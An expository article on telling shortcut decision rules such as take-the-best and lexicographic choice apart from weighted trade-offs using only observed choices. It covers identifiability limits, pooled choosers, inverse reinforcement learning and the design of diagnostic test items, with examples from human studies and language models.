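# Identifying shortcut decision rules from choices, in people and in AI models

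## The decision rules to be told apart

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options based on facts about them. Psychologists and economists have collected such rules since the 1950s, mostly to describe people, and researchers now look for them in AI models too. Suppose a language model has to recommend one of two drugs. Drug A causes serious side effects in 2% of patients and helps 40% of them. Drug B causes serious side effects in 3% and helps 45%. The model picks A, but that choice alone doesn't show which rule it used. It may have weighed B's extra percentage point of risk against its five extra points of benefit and judged that the risk mattered more, or it may have compared only the side-effect rates.

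The two explanations predict different choices when the safer drug is worse overall. If drug B's success rate rises, say to 90%, and nothing else changes, a model that weighs risk against benefit will switch to B once the benefit is large enough. A model that goes by safety alone will keep recommending A, even if B cures everyone. Someone who has only seen the model choose between drugs similar in both safety and benefit gets no warning of this. The safety-only rule is not always a fault. A hospital might want safety to act as a veto, and would then need to know that the model applies one.

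Asking a model what drove its decision is not enough to identify its decision rule. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) had language models choose between two options that differed on four graded attributes, and reconstructed from the choices which attribute had driven each decision. The attributes that the models named as most important agreed only partially with the reconstructed ones.

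An option is anything the chooser could pick. An attribute is a way in which options differ, such as price or safety, and its weight is how much a given difference in that attribute counts towards the choice.

The study of shortcuts began with Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), in which he objected that there was no evidence that people performed the calculations economic theory ascribed to them, and proposed that they look for an option that is good enough. Amos Tversky added two rules, the lexicographic semiorder in 1969 and elimination by aspects in 1972. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) measured the effort a rule takes by counting its elementary operations, such as reading a value or comparing two values. They also stressed that the same person uses different rules at different times, depending for instance on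 the number of options, which makes it harder to find a single rule behind a set of choices. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) asked how often take-the-best, a rule that uses very little information, gets the right answer.

### Cues and their validity

Some choices have a right answer that the chooser does not know. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's example is the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. An attribute that helps to infer the unknown fact is a cue: a city with a soccer team in the top league, say, is probably the larger one. The validity of a cue is how often it points to the correct option when it distinguishes between the two:

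$$v_i = P\left[\,t(a) > t(b) \mid a_i \text{ positive},\ b_i \text{ negative}\,\right]$$

Here *t* is the true quantity, in this case population, and *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the two cities' values on cue *i*. Among the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the soccer cue has a validity of .87. The cue for being the national capital has a validity of 1.00, and the cue for being in the former East Germany has a validity of .51, barely above chance. A cue with high validity can still be rarely useful, as the capital cue distinguishes between the cities in only 2% of pairs, compared with 30% for the soccer cue.

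Validities are facts about the world, and a chooser may or may not use them as its weights. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for combining predictors, gives different weights because it allows for overlap between cues. When the choice is a matter of taste, as with two jobs or two holidays, no option is correct, so attributes have no validity and the chooser can only rank them by how much they matter to it.

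### The rules as procedures

Under the *weighted additive rule*, the chooser multiplies each of an option's attribute values by that attribute's weight, adds the products, and picks the option with the highest total. The rule uses every value and every weight, and many writers treat it as the standard for a good decision.

*Tallying* uses no weights. The chooser counts the attributes on which each option is better and picks the option with the higher count. The equal-weight rule that Payne and colleagues simulated is similar, but it adds up the attribute values themselves. The two rules always agree when the information is complete and every attribute is yes/no. They can differ when attributes are graded, because a large lead on one attribute can determine which option has the higher sum but counts only once in a tally.

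*Take-the-best* runs through the cues one at a time:

1. Look at the most valid cue.
2. If one option has a positive value on it and the other does not, choose the positive one and stop.
3. Otherwise go on to the next most valid cue and repeat.
4. If no cue distinguishes between the options, guess.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein designed take-the-best for facts that people retrieve from memory, and gave it a first step in which a chooser who has heard of only one of the two options picks that one. This step isn't needed when the question includes both options and all their attributes, as in the drug example. A *lexicographic rule* checks attributes in order of importance and decides by the first on which the options differ, as a dictionary orders two words by the first letter that differs. Take-the-best is the lexicographic rule that orders attributes by validity.

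A *lexicographic semiorder* adds a threshold below which differences count as ties. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gives the example of an employer who cares far more about intelligence than about experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer picks the one with more experience. This rule can lead to circular choices. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 122 and 124 and six, four and two years of experience, respectively. The first beats the second on experience, the second beats the third on experience, and the third beats the first on intelligence. Tversky tested for this pattern with gambles whose odds differed by small steps. He selected eight students who had shown signs of it in a first session, and six of them went on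 to make circular choices.

*Elimination by aspects* works on any number of options. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, and a graded attribute can be turned into one with a cutoff, such as "costs less than $500". *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) sets out Tversky's procedure step by step. The chooser considers only the aspects that some, but not all, of the remaining options have, draws one at random with probability proportional to its weight, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. The random draw matters for testing because a chooser who follows the rule perfectly can still answer the same question differently on different days. Tversky took the order of aspects to be fixed on any one occasion and to vary between occasions with the chooser's state of mind. Other authors use the name more loosely. Payne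 and colleagues simulated a version in which the chooser goes through the attributes in a fixed order of importance, which removes this source of variation.

The last two rules compare options with cutoffs, not with each other. An option passes a *conjunctive* screen if it meets the cutoff on every important attribute, and a *disjunctive* screen if it meets the cutoff on at least one. Simon starts with a single cutoff, the lowest price a house seller will accept, and extends the idea to choices whose attributes have no common unit. A job, for example, is satisfactory if it reaches the required level on each of salary, climate and prestige. Decision Science News' *Strategies for decision making* reproduces textbook definitions by Reid Hastie and Robyn Dawes, which allow either screen to be used in two ways. The chooser can take the first option that passes, or keep all those that pass and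 compare them by some other rule. In the first use, the order in which the options arrive affects the choice.

### One pair of options, three rules

In this example, options A and B each have a yes/no value on four cues. Ranking the cues by weight or by validity gives the same order, with cue 1 first.

| | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Cue 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | .4 | .3 | .2 | .1 |
| Option A | yes | no | no | no |
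| Option B | no | yes | yes | no |

Counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0, the weighted additive rule gives A a total of .4 and B a total of .3 + .2 = .5, so B wins. Tallying also gives B, by two cues to one. Take-the-best gives A, because cue 1 distinguishes between the options and the chooser stops there, without using cues 2 and 3.

Elimination by aspects can select either option in this pair, depending on which cue the chooser draws. Only the first three cues separate the options, and their weights add up to .9. The chooser picks A if it draws cue 1 before the other two, which happens with probability .4/.9, or about 44%, and picks B otherwise. A screen that requires a yes can't separate the options, because both fail a conjunctive screen on all four cues and both pass a disjunctive one. This is why a screen often needs a second rule to make the final choice.

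### Simple is not the same as non-compensatory

The weighted additive rule and tallying are both *compensatory*: a large enough advantage on some attributes can outweigh a disadvantage on another. B loses on the most important cue and wins anyway. Take-the-best is *non-compensatory*, meaning that at least one attribute's verdict cannot be outweighed by the others. Add twenty more cues that all favour B, each less valid than cue 1, and take-the-best still gives A. (A weighted sum with steep enough weights would give A as well, a complication for the next section.)

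The other rules on the list are also non-compensatory, but they rule out compensation at different points. In a lexicographic semiorder, the first attribute settles the choice regardless of the others only when the gap on it exceeds the threshold. A conjunctive screen rejects an option that fails any one cutoff, however well it does on the other attributes. With a disjunctive screen, meeting one cutoff is enough to keep an option, even if it does badly on everything else. In elimination by aspects, a dropped option never returns.

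Tallying shows that a rule can be very simple without being non-compensatory, since it uses all the cues and ignores their weights. Take-the-best keeps the order of the cues but ignores most of their values, so a test for simplicity could pick out either rule. A non-compensatory choice also doesn't have to come from saving effort. Gigerenzer and Goldstein mention a person in deep financial trouble who has one way out that involves killing someone and one that does not. No sum of money makes up for the killing, and most people would think less of someone who thought it did.

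Ignoring information does not always reduce accuracy. Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared decision rules on all 3,403 pairs of 83 German cities, using nine cues. They simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew between 0% and 100% of the cue values for those they recognised. Averaged over the levels of knowledge they tabulated, take-the-best was right in 65.8% of comparisons, multiple regression in 65.7% and tallying in 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 cue values per question, while the other methods used all 20 (nine cues plus recognition, for two cities).

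One weighted rule did worse, at 62.3%, because it counted every "no" against a city, so a familiar city with many known negatives often lost to one the simulated person had never heard of. The difference disappeared when Gigerenzer and Goldstein gave the rule the same recognition step as take-the-best, so the weighting did not cause it. The top scores were close partly because the averages include many simulated people who recognised few cities and often had to guess, whatever their rule. But the scores were still close when all cue values were known, at 69.4% for regression and 69.1% for take-the-best.

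That is only one environment, and it favors take-the-best. Payne and colleagues simulated ten rules over a range of choice problems and found that no single shortcut did well in all of them, although several beat the weighted additive rule under time pressure. They also cite earlier simulations by Johnson and Payne in which some shortcuts fell almost to chance when the choice sets contained no dominated options, which are options that another option matches or beats on every attribute. Because shortcuts can do well in some environments, a high score does not show that a chooser weighs everything, nor does evidence of a shortcut show that it chooses badly.

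### Two senses of "shortcut"

In the psychology of choice, a shortcut is a rule that leaves out some of the relevant information. From here on, "shortcut" on its own means a non-compensatory rule, so tallying does not count. Machine-learning researchers often use the word for a network's reliance on a cue that only happened to predict the right answer in its training data. For example, if every photograph of a cow in a training set shows grass, a network may learn to answer "cow" partly or wholly because of the grass, and it will then misclassify a cow on a beach.

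A system can rely on an accidental cue, use a cue that nothing else can outweigh, or do both. A network that adds up evidence from the grass, the animal's outline and its colour relies on an accidental cue, but it combines its cues in a compensatory way, so a clear enough outline will outweigh missing grass. The drug model that goes by safety alone uses a relevant cue, since side effects are a good reason to prefer one drug to another, and it is unusual only in that nothing can outweigh them. A network that uses only the grass does both.

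Reliance on an accidental cue and use of a non-compensatory rule call for different tests. An experimenter tests for the first by breaking the link between the cue and the right answer, as the beach photograph does. The experimenter tests for the second by holding the deciding attribute fixed while making the other attributes favour the opposite choice more and more strongly. If the network fails to recognise the cow on the beach, the missing grass evidently mattered, but that one failure doesn't show whether a clearer view of the cow would have outweighed it.

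## Why different rules can produce the same choices

Take-the-best and the weighted additive rule led to different choices between options A and B only because the weights were .4, .3, .2 and .1. If the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1 instead, A scores 8 and B scores 4 + 2 = 6, so the weighted additive rule picks A, as take-the-best does. With these weights, the two rules lead to the same choice for every pair of options that four yes/no cues allow, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell which rule was used.

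### Weights too steep for a trade-off

The overlap arises whenever each cue's weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it:

$$w_i > w_{i+1} + w_{i+2} + \cdots + w_n \qquad \text{for every cue } i \text{ before the last}$$

To prove it, take any two options with different cue values, and let *k* be the first cue on which they differ. Call the option with a yes on cue *k* the leader. Cues before *k* add the same amount to both totals, so cue *k* puts the leader ahead by *w<sub>k</sub>*. At worst, the leader has a no and the other option a yes on every later cue, which reduces the lead by the sum of the later weights. By the inequality, that sum is smaller than *w<sub>k</sub>*, so the leader still has the higher total. A lexicographic rule also picks the leader, because it stops at cue *k*.

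The inequality is also necessary for the rules to agree on every possible pair. If a cue's weight is no larger than the sum of the later weights, an option with a yes on that cue alone will lose to or tie with an option that has a yes on every later cue instead, when the choice is made by weighted sum. A lexicographic rule will pick the first option. The weights .4, .3, .2 and .1 violate the inequality at the first cue, since .4 is less than .3 + .2 + .1 = .6.

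With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each option's cue values can be read as a binary number. A yes on only the first cue gives 1000, or eight, while a yes on only the other three gives 0111, or seven. A lexicographic rule compares these numbers digit by digit from the left, which always finds the larger one, so it chooses the same option as adding up the weights.

Graded attributes need steeper weights, because a rival can now be several steps ahead on each later attribute. If every attribute has *L* evenly spaced levels, numbered from 0 to *L* − 1, the condition becomes

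$$w_i > (L-1)\,(w_{i+1} + w_{i+2} + \cdots + w_n)$$

The proof is the same, except that the leader may be only one level ahead on attribute *k* while the rival is up to *L* − 1 levels ahead on each attribute after it. For three levels, weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 are enough. An option with levels 1, 0, 0, 0 has a total of 27, and an option with levels 0, 2, 2, 2 has 18 + 6 + 2 = 26. Under weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the totals would be 8 and 14, so the weighted additive rule would choose the second option even though the first is better on the most important attribute. Whether a set of weights permits trade-offs therefore also depends on the options available.

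### Refuting the shortcut is possible, confirming it is not

A few choices can be enough to refute a lexicographic rule. Suppose that a chooser who makes no slips prefers an option with only cue 1 to an option with only cue 2 and to an option with only cue 3. Any lexicographic rule that fits these choices must rank cue 1 above cues 2 and 3, so it predicts that the chooser will also prefer the option with cue 1 to an option with both cues 2 and 3. If the chooser picks the option with cues 2 and 3 instead, no lexicographic rule fits all three choices.

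No set of choices can refute the weighted family in the same way when the chooser really is lexicographic. Suppose someone follows such a rule through a thousand choices. The options shown have only finitely many values, so each attribute has a smallest and a largest difference among them. Give the least important attribute any positive weight and work upwards, making each weight large enough for the smallest difference on its attribute to outweigh the largest differences on all the later ones put together. The resulting weighted sum reproduces all thousand choices. (The lexicographic semiorder is an exception, because no fixed weighted sum produces the circular choices it can lead to. Tests that change the set of options make use of this.)

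So a perfect record of lexicographic choices only sets a lower limit on how much more weight the chooser gives to the most important attribute. Suppose the drug model still prefers a drug with 2% side effects and a 40% success rate to one with 3% and 90%. If the model uses a weighted sum, it must count a percentage point of side effects as worth more than 50 points of success rate. Raising the second drug's success rate to 100%, the maximum, would lift that limit only to 60. Shrinking the side-effect gap to a tenth of a point as well would lift it to 600, but a chooser that treats such small gaps as ties may then switch to the more effective drug without weighing the two attributes. The tester can conclude that the model made no trade-off within the range tested.

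How much this matters depends on where the model will be used. If the cues are yes/no and the tester has tried every combination, a weighted sum with steeply declining weights and a lexicographic rule will always make the same recommendations, and only evidence about how the model reaches its decisions could distinguish them. The two rules can make different recommendations in untested cases if the attributes are graded and the model may later be used on options that differ by more than those in the test.

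### Attributes without a smallest step

The weights above work because the attributes have a smallest step. Continuous attributes have no smallest step, and a lexicographic preference over two of them has no utility function, which means the options can't be assigned numbers so that the preferred option always has the higher one. The standard example goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu.

Such numbers cannot exist for drugs that vary continuously in safety and benefit when safety comes first. If they did, then at any one level of safety, the drug with full benefit would have a higher number than the drug with none, leaving a gap between the two numbers. At any higher level of safety, even the drug with no benefit would beat every drug at the lower level, so the gap at the higher level would lie entirely above the gap at the lower one. No two gaps would overlap. Each gap would contain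 a fraction, a ratio of two whole numbers, so every safety level would have its own fraction. That is impossible because a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions.

A lexicographic rule that compares options on safety first, and on benefit only when safety is tied, differs from every weighted sum of the two. With any fixed weights, a large difference in benefit can outweigh a small enough gap in safety, and the two rules then choose differently. Putting more weight on safety shrinks the gaps at which this happens. An experiment contains finitely many pairs of options, so there is always a weighted sum that disagrees with the lexicographic rule only at gaps smaller than any in the experiment, and therefore makes the same choice on every pair.

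### Checklists that maximise utility

The overlap extends beyond weighted sums. Economists commonly model a rational chooser as someone who assigns every option a utility and picks the option with the highest. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *A million answers to twenty questions*, proved that choosing by going through a list of yes/no properties is nearly equivalent to maximizing utility. In their example, a used-car buyer asks for a car below a certain price, then one with a manual transmission, then a sports car, then an Italian one. At each step the buyer drops the cars that lack the property, or drops none if all the remaining cars lack it.

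This looks like pure elimination, but the buyer acts as if maximising a utility function. To construct it, write a 1 for each property an option has and a 0 for each it lacks, and read the string as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. An option with only the first and fourth properties gets 1/2 + 1/16 = .5625. These are the steep weights again, halved at each step. (An endless list needs some extra care, because 1/2 equals 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on for ever, and the proof gets round this.)

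The result requires the buyer to use the same list in the same order for every set of options, and to finish each choice after finitely many steps. A camera buyer who starts with the top shelf breaks the first condition, because rearranging the cameras could change the purchase. Mandler and colleagues also prove the converse, that anyone who maximises a utility function over finite sets of options could make the same choices with a checklist. For some infinite sets, a checklist can only get closer and closer to the choice. The checklist can also be short. Twenty properties are enough to rank options at a million levels of preference, because 20 yes/no answers have more than a million possible combinations.

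The theorem allows almost anything as a property. Its general proof uses properties of the form "has a utility of at least *r*", which nobody can check without having already made the trade-offs. But a checklist of simple cutoffs can also imitate a trade-off if it returns to the same attribute. A job seeker might check for a salary of at least $50,000, then a commute under 30 minutes, then a salary of at least $60,000. Offered $65,000 with a 45-minute commute or $45,000 with a 20-minute one, the job seeker takes the higher salary. If the nearer job paid $52,000 instead, the job seeker would take that one. An observer would probably conclude that a commute 25 minutes shorter is worth between $13,000 and $20,000 to the job seeker, who never compared time with money.

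You also can't tell from someone's choices which checklist they are using. Mandler and colleagues describe a rule for prescribing an antibiotic to children with pneumonia. The doctor doesn't prescribe it if the fever has lasted less than two days, doesn't prescribe it if the child is under three, and otherwise does. This rule can be written as a checklist of three properties, or as a single, more complicated property that leads to exactly the same prescriptions.

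### Why a weighted sum fits shortcut users so well

In ordinary data, the two rules usually agree even when the weights aren't steep. Four yes/no cues allow 16 different options and so 120 pairs. Take-the-best and the weighted additive rule with the original, mild weights of .4, .3, .2 and .1 pick the same option in 112 of them. In five more the weighted totals tie, and in only three do the rules pick opposite options. Each of those three sets cue 1 against cues 2 and 3 together. In 65 of the 120 pairs, one option is at least as good as the other on every cue, so almost any sensible rule would choose it. Someone who draws pairs at random will see the rules disagree outright about once in 40 questions, and may take the resulting choice for a mistake by the chooser. This is why it helps to choose test questions on which the rules disagree.

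Correlated attributes make different rules even harder to tell apart. If safer drugs also tend to work better and cost less, the option that wins on the most important attribute usually wins on the others as well. When four attributes are uncorrelated and vary equally, totals computed with the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 correlate at .97 with totals computed with the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. If each pair of attributes correlates at .5, the correlation between the totals rises to .99.

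Psychologists found this insensitivity to weights when they compared human judgment with formulas. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes reviewed situations in which weighted sums whose weights were random except for having the right sign predicted outcomes better than human judges did, and better than models fitted to the judges' own decisions. He later argued for such formulas more generally in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, where "improper" means that the weights were not chosen to give the best possible prediction. Dawes wanted to predict real outcomes, such as graduate students' grades, rather than explain how judges think. But if random weights predict nearly as well as the best ones, a model's accurate predictions are poor evidence that a chooser uses that model's weights.

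Hoffman (1960) had recognized earlier that a formula can match a clinician's judgments without matching the thinking behind them. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* proposed to describe how a clinician judges patients by fitting a weighted sum to the clinician's judgments. Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals can share a chemical composition but differ in crystal structure. He accepted that his formulas might differ from the clinician's thinking in a similar way. By "mental process" he meant only a mathematical relationship between the information a clinician receives and the judgment the clinician makes, and he considered the process adequately described if the formula predicted well.

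Hoffman also warned that fitted weights can mislead even as a description. In an example he took from a textbook, the judgments correlate at .4 with one cue and not at all with another, while the two cues correlate with each other at .707. Regression gives the first cue a weight of .8 and the second −.566, even if the judge never saw the second cue. Hoffman's remedy was to multiply each weight by the cue's own correlation with the judgments and divide by the share of variance that the whole formula explains. This gives the first cue a weight of 1 (.8 × .4 / .32) and the second a weight of 0.

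A model can predict choices well without describing how people make them. Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, varied the number of apartments on offer, expecting people to change how they chose as the sets grew. They fitted a logit choice model, in which the odds of choosing an option depend on its weighted advantage, and also analysed records of people's thinking. The attributes that people used and the fitted weights changed with the size of the set, as Johnson and Meyer had predicted. They had also expected the model's predictions to get worse, but this did not happen. The changing weights were thus a better sign than the fit that the model did not describe how people chose, because someone with one stable set of weights should not need new ones when more apartments are added.

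One remedy is to offer more hard trade-offs, where an option that is better on one attribute is worse on another. However, *Correlation Conflict and Choice* (1993) predicted that people make more trade-offs and use more of the information when attributes conflict in this way. If so, the questions that best separate the rules may also lead some choosers to drop their usual shortcut.

### Many choosers pooled together

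The discussion so far has assumed that one chooser made all the choices. But experimenters often pool answers from many people, and the pooled answers can look as if they came from weighing attributes even when no one in the group weighed them.

Imagine 100 people choosing between a safer drug and a more effective one. Fifty of them choose the safer drug unless the difference in safety is below their threshold, in which case they choose the more effective one. Their thresholds are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 percentage points, with ten people at each. The other fifty choose the more effective drug unless the difference in benefit is below their threshold, in which case they choose the safer one. Their thresholds are 2.5, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5 and 22.5 points, again with ten people at each. The table shows how many people choose the safer drug.

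| Safety gap | Benefit gap 5 | Benefit gap 10 | Benefit gap 15 | Benefit gap 20 | Benefit gap 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 points | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 points | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 points | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 5 points | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

With a safety gap of 1 and a benefit gap of 5, for example, ten safety-first people notice the safety gap and choose the safer drug, and so do the forty benefit-first people who ignore a benefit gap of 5. Each extra point of safety moves ten more people to the safer drug, and every five extra points of benefit move ten back. The whole table follows a weighted sum in which one point of safety is worth five points of benefit, even though each person decides each question on a single attribute.

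The pool stops resembling a weighted sum outside the table. With a safety gap of 5 points, raising the benefit gap from 25 to 60 changes no one's choice, because all fifty safety-first people notice the safety gap and decide without considering benefit. A policymaker who believed in the weighted sum would have expected all of them to switch. Asking each person several questions would also distinguish the pool from a weighted sum, because each individual's answers jump from one drug to the other at a threshold.

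One chooser's choices can also mix several rules if the chooser changes rules between occasions, as Payne and colleagues stressed that people do. A language model's answers to many wordings of a question can mix rules too, if the wording affects which rule the model applies.

Economists have worked out when an analyst can recover the hidden types in a pool, and in general the analyst can't. Suppose that each person has a fixed ranking of the options, and that the analyst knows what share of people choose each option from every possible set. Peter Fishburn found two different populations that produce exactly the same shares. In one, half the people rank four options *a, b, c, d* and half rank them *b, a, d, c*. In the other, half rank them *a, b, d, c* and half *b, a, c, d*. In both populations, half the people choose *a* and half choose *b* whenever both are available. If only one of those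 two is available, everyone chooses it. If the only options are *c* and *d*, half choose each.

The shares of the types are identified if no two different mixtures of the types lead to the same data. Chambers and Turansick (2024), in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice*, proved that with *n* options this is possible only if the analyst allows at most

$$(n-2)\,2^{\,n-1} + 2$$

different rankings. The number of possible rankings, *n*!, grows far faster. Four options have 24 rankings, of which the analyst can allow 18. With five options the limit is 50 out of 120, and with nine the analyst must rule out more than 99.5% of all rankings before looking at the data. Staying under the limit is not enough either, since Fishburn's example uses only four.

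One way to rule out rankings is to assume that everyone chooses lexicographically. Three yes/no cues make eight possible options, which can be ranked in 40,320 ways. If everyone agrees that a yes is better than a no, only six of those rankings are lexicographic, one for each order of the cues. But a tester who wants to know whether people take shortcuts can't assume they choose lexicographically, because a lexicographic rule is itself a shortcut.

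*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) shows when an analyst can recover how common each type is from the shares of choices in a single set of options, knowing in advance only which options each type could ever choose. Recovery is almost always possible if every type can be paired with a different option that it might choose. If no such pairing exists, recovery is impossible, however many people are in the data. A single question with two options can therefore reveal the shares of at most two types.

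In one application close to the question of shortcuts, some consumers care only about attribute 1, some only about attribute 2, and some about both. Of the four goods, consumers who care about a single attribute could choose only *x* or *z*, while those who care about both could choose any. Pairing the attribute-1 type with *x*, the attribute-2 type with *z* and the remaining type with one of the other goods satisfies the condition, so an analyst can work out from one set of choices how many people care about both attributes. The result holds "almost always" because there can be coincidences: if the two single-attribute types happen to choose *x* equally often, the analyst can't tell them apart. With linked answers from the same people on three occasions (two are not enough), the analyst can also recover how often each type chooses each good, if a stronger version of the pairing condition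 holds. Both results depend on knowing in advance what each type would never choose, and a weighted sum with adjustable weights rules out very few choices.

The problem is harder still if a person may switch rules from one question to the next. In *Decision Rules in Choice Under Risk*, Seror (2026) studied 686 people who each made 500 to 700 choices between two gambles. He tested which of ten rules could justify each choice, including rules that compare the gambles' most likely payoffs or their worst ones. Two of the ten rules are to pick the option on the left and to pick the one on the right. Together, those two can justify any sequence of choices, so finding a mixture of rules that fits a person's choices does not show that the person used those rules.

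Seror therefore looked for the explanation that relies most heavily on a few rules. On average, this explanation used the equivalent of about 1.8 equally used rules per person, and for 64.1% of people it was more concentrated than random choice would plausibly allow. He also removed rules from the library in varying orders to check whether each was indispensable. The most useful single rule, comparing the most likely payoffs, was indispensable in only about 40% of these checks because other rules could often replace it. Because the method favors explanations concentrated on a few rules, a person who switches between five rules may appear to use two.

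### What an agent wants and how it decides

Each comparison above held something fixed, such as the order of the cues or the assumption that a yes is better than a no. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, has to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour without such assumptions. It describes goals as a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the process that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner, which can contain any bias or shortcut.

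"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any reward function is compatible with any pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner, meaning the process that turns the reward function into choices. For example, the drug model that goes by safety alone might have a reward function that counts only safety and a planner that picks the highest-scoring drug. Its reward function might instead weigh safety and benefit equally, with a planner that ignores benefit. The reward function might even favour harm to patients, with a planner that always picks the lowest-scoring drug. All three versions would recommend the same drugs. More observation would not show which one is right, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

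Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any such program also determines the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Some absurd explanations add only a few lines to that program, such as that the agent wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit, or that it wants exactly whatever it does at each moment. Any sensible explanation can also be reversed by adding two minus signs, so that the agent has the opposite goals and chooses as badly as possible.

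The argument depends on an assumption and a conjecture. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, so the proofs assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, because a full account of human bias would need so much detail. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. The reversed explanation doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't tell a goal from its opposite by choosing the simpler explanation.

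Knowing which explanation is right matters to someone who wants to act on an agent's behalf or correct its mistakes, but not to someone who only wants to predict its choices, since the rival explanations all predict the same ones. For example, pointing out the success rates to the drug model might change its recommendation if it overlooks benefit by mistake, but should not if its only objective is safety.

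Armstrong and Mindermann themselves propose adding assumptions about what counts as a plausible goal or as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people must share some, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong.

Economists have long fixed the decision rule in advance. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that treat people as maximising their expected reward over time, with random influences that the observer can't see. Once the rule is fixed, much less remains open. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour then determines the reward function except for a "potential", an adjustment that depends on the situation and leaves the choices unchanged. A convention about where to put the zero can settle the potential.

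Rawat and Rust describe a project that used this approach to infer travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, improving the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. This improvement shows that the inferred preferences are good enough for choosing routes. It is weaker evidence that travellers maximise anything, for the same reason that Hoffman could learn little about how clinicians think from a good fit.

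If the assumed rule is wrong, the inferred goals can be badly wrong too. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. It also cites a finding by Hong and colleagues that, with continuous actions, even a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward. A common assumption called noisy rationality is more forgiving. It assumes that agents make mistakes but are more likely to take better actions, and it can still reveal which behaviour would serve the agent best, as long as the agent takes the best action more often than any other.

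Schwarzer and colleagues instead collect examples of behaviour for which the goal is already known and train a network to infer the goal directly from behaviour, without assuming any decision rule. On an existing benchmark of flawed behaviour, the method came close to the best possible score. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred goals from demonstrations of any quality as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. The method is guaranteed to work only if new agents behave in the same range of ways as the agents in the examples. An agent with different goals and a different decision rule could behave exactly like one of the example agents, and the network would then assign it the wrong goal.

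## Choosing test questions on which the rules disagree

Take-the-best and the weighted additive rule rarely disagree on pairs drawn at random, so a tester needs diagnostic items to tell them apart. These are choice problems on which the candidate rules predict different answers. Psychologists learned how much this matters from a long dispute about gambles.

### The priority heuristic

Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic in 2006 to explain how people choose between gambles. It is a lexicographic rule with thresholds. When each gamble has two possible prizes and no losses, the chooser proceeds as follows:

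1. Compare the lowest prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer (rounded to a number such as 10, 20 or 50), take the gamble with the better lowest prize.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of ending up with the lowest prize. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the smaller chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher top prize.

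The heuristic's proposers reported that it predicted the majority's choice in 87% of 260 published problems. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people weigh every prize by a distorted version of its probability, predicted it in 77%. But Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011) point out in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making* that the heuristic and one version of prospect theory made the same prediction in 89% of the problems in the original study. A person who followed that version without error would therefore have agreed with the heuristic on all of those problems. The ten-point lead is better evidence than the 87%, but it can only come from the few problems on which the two theories disagreed.

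Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Do People Make Decisions Under Risk Based on Ignorance?*, ran three studies with problems that distinguish the priority heuristic from prospect theory. The heuristic predicted choices well when prospect theory made the same prediction and very badly when the predictions differed.

*One-reason decision making in risky choice?* (Hilbig, 2008) shows how much the choice of questions can change an agreement rate. Hilbig gave 41 students 36 pairs of gambles. For each pair, he counted how many of three other considerations favoured the heuristic's choice: the two attributes it had not used to decide, and the expected value (the average payoff). In one pair, the first gamble pays 4,000 with a 40% chance or 1,200 with a 60% chance, and the second pays 3,150 or 950 with even chances. The heuristic picks the second because it has better odds of its larger prize, although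 both prizes and the expected value favour the first. If people decide on one attribute, the other considerations should not affect their choices.

| Other considerations favouring the heuristic's choice | Choices that agreed with the heuristic |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| One | 39% |
| Two | 96% |
| All three | 96% |

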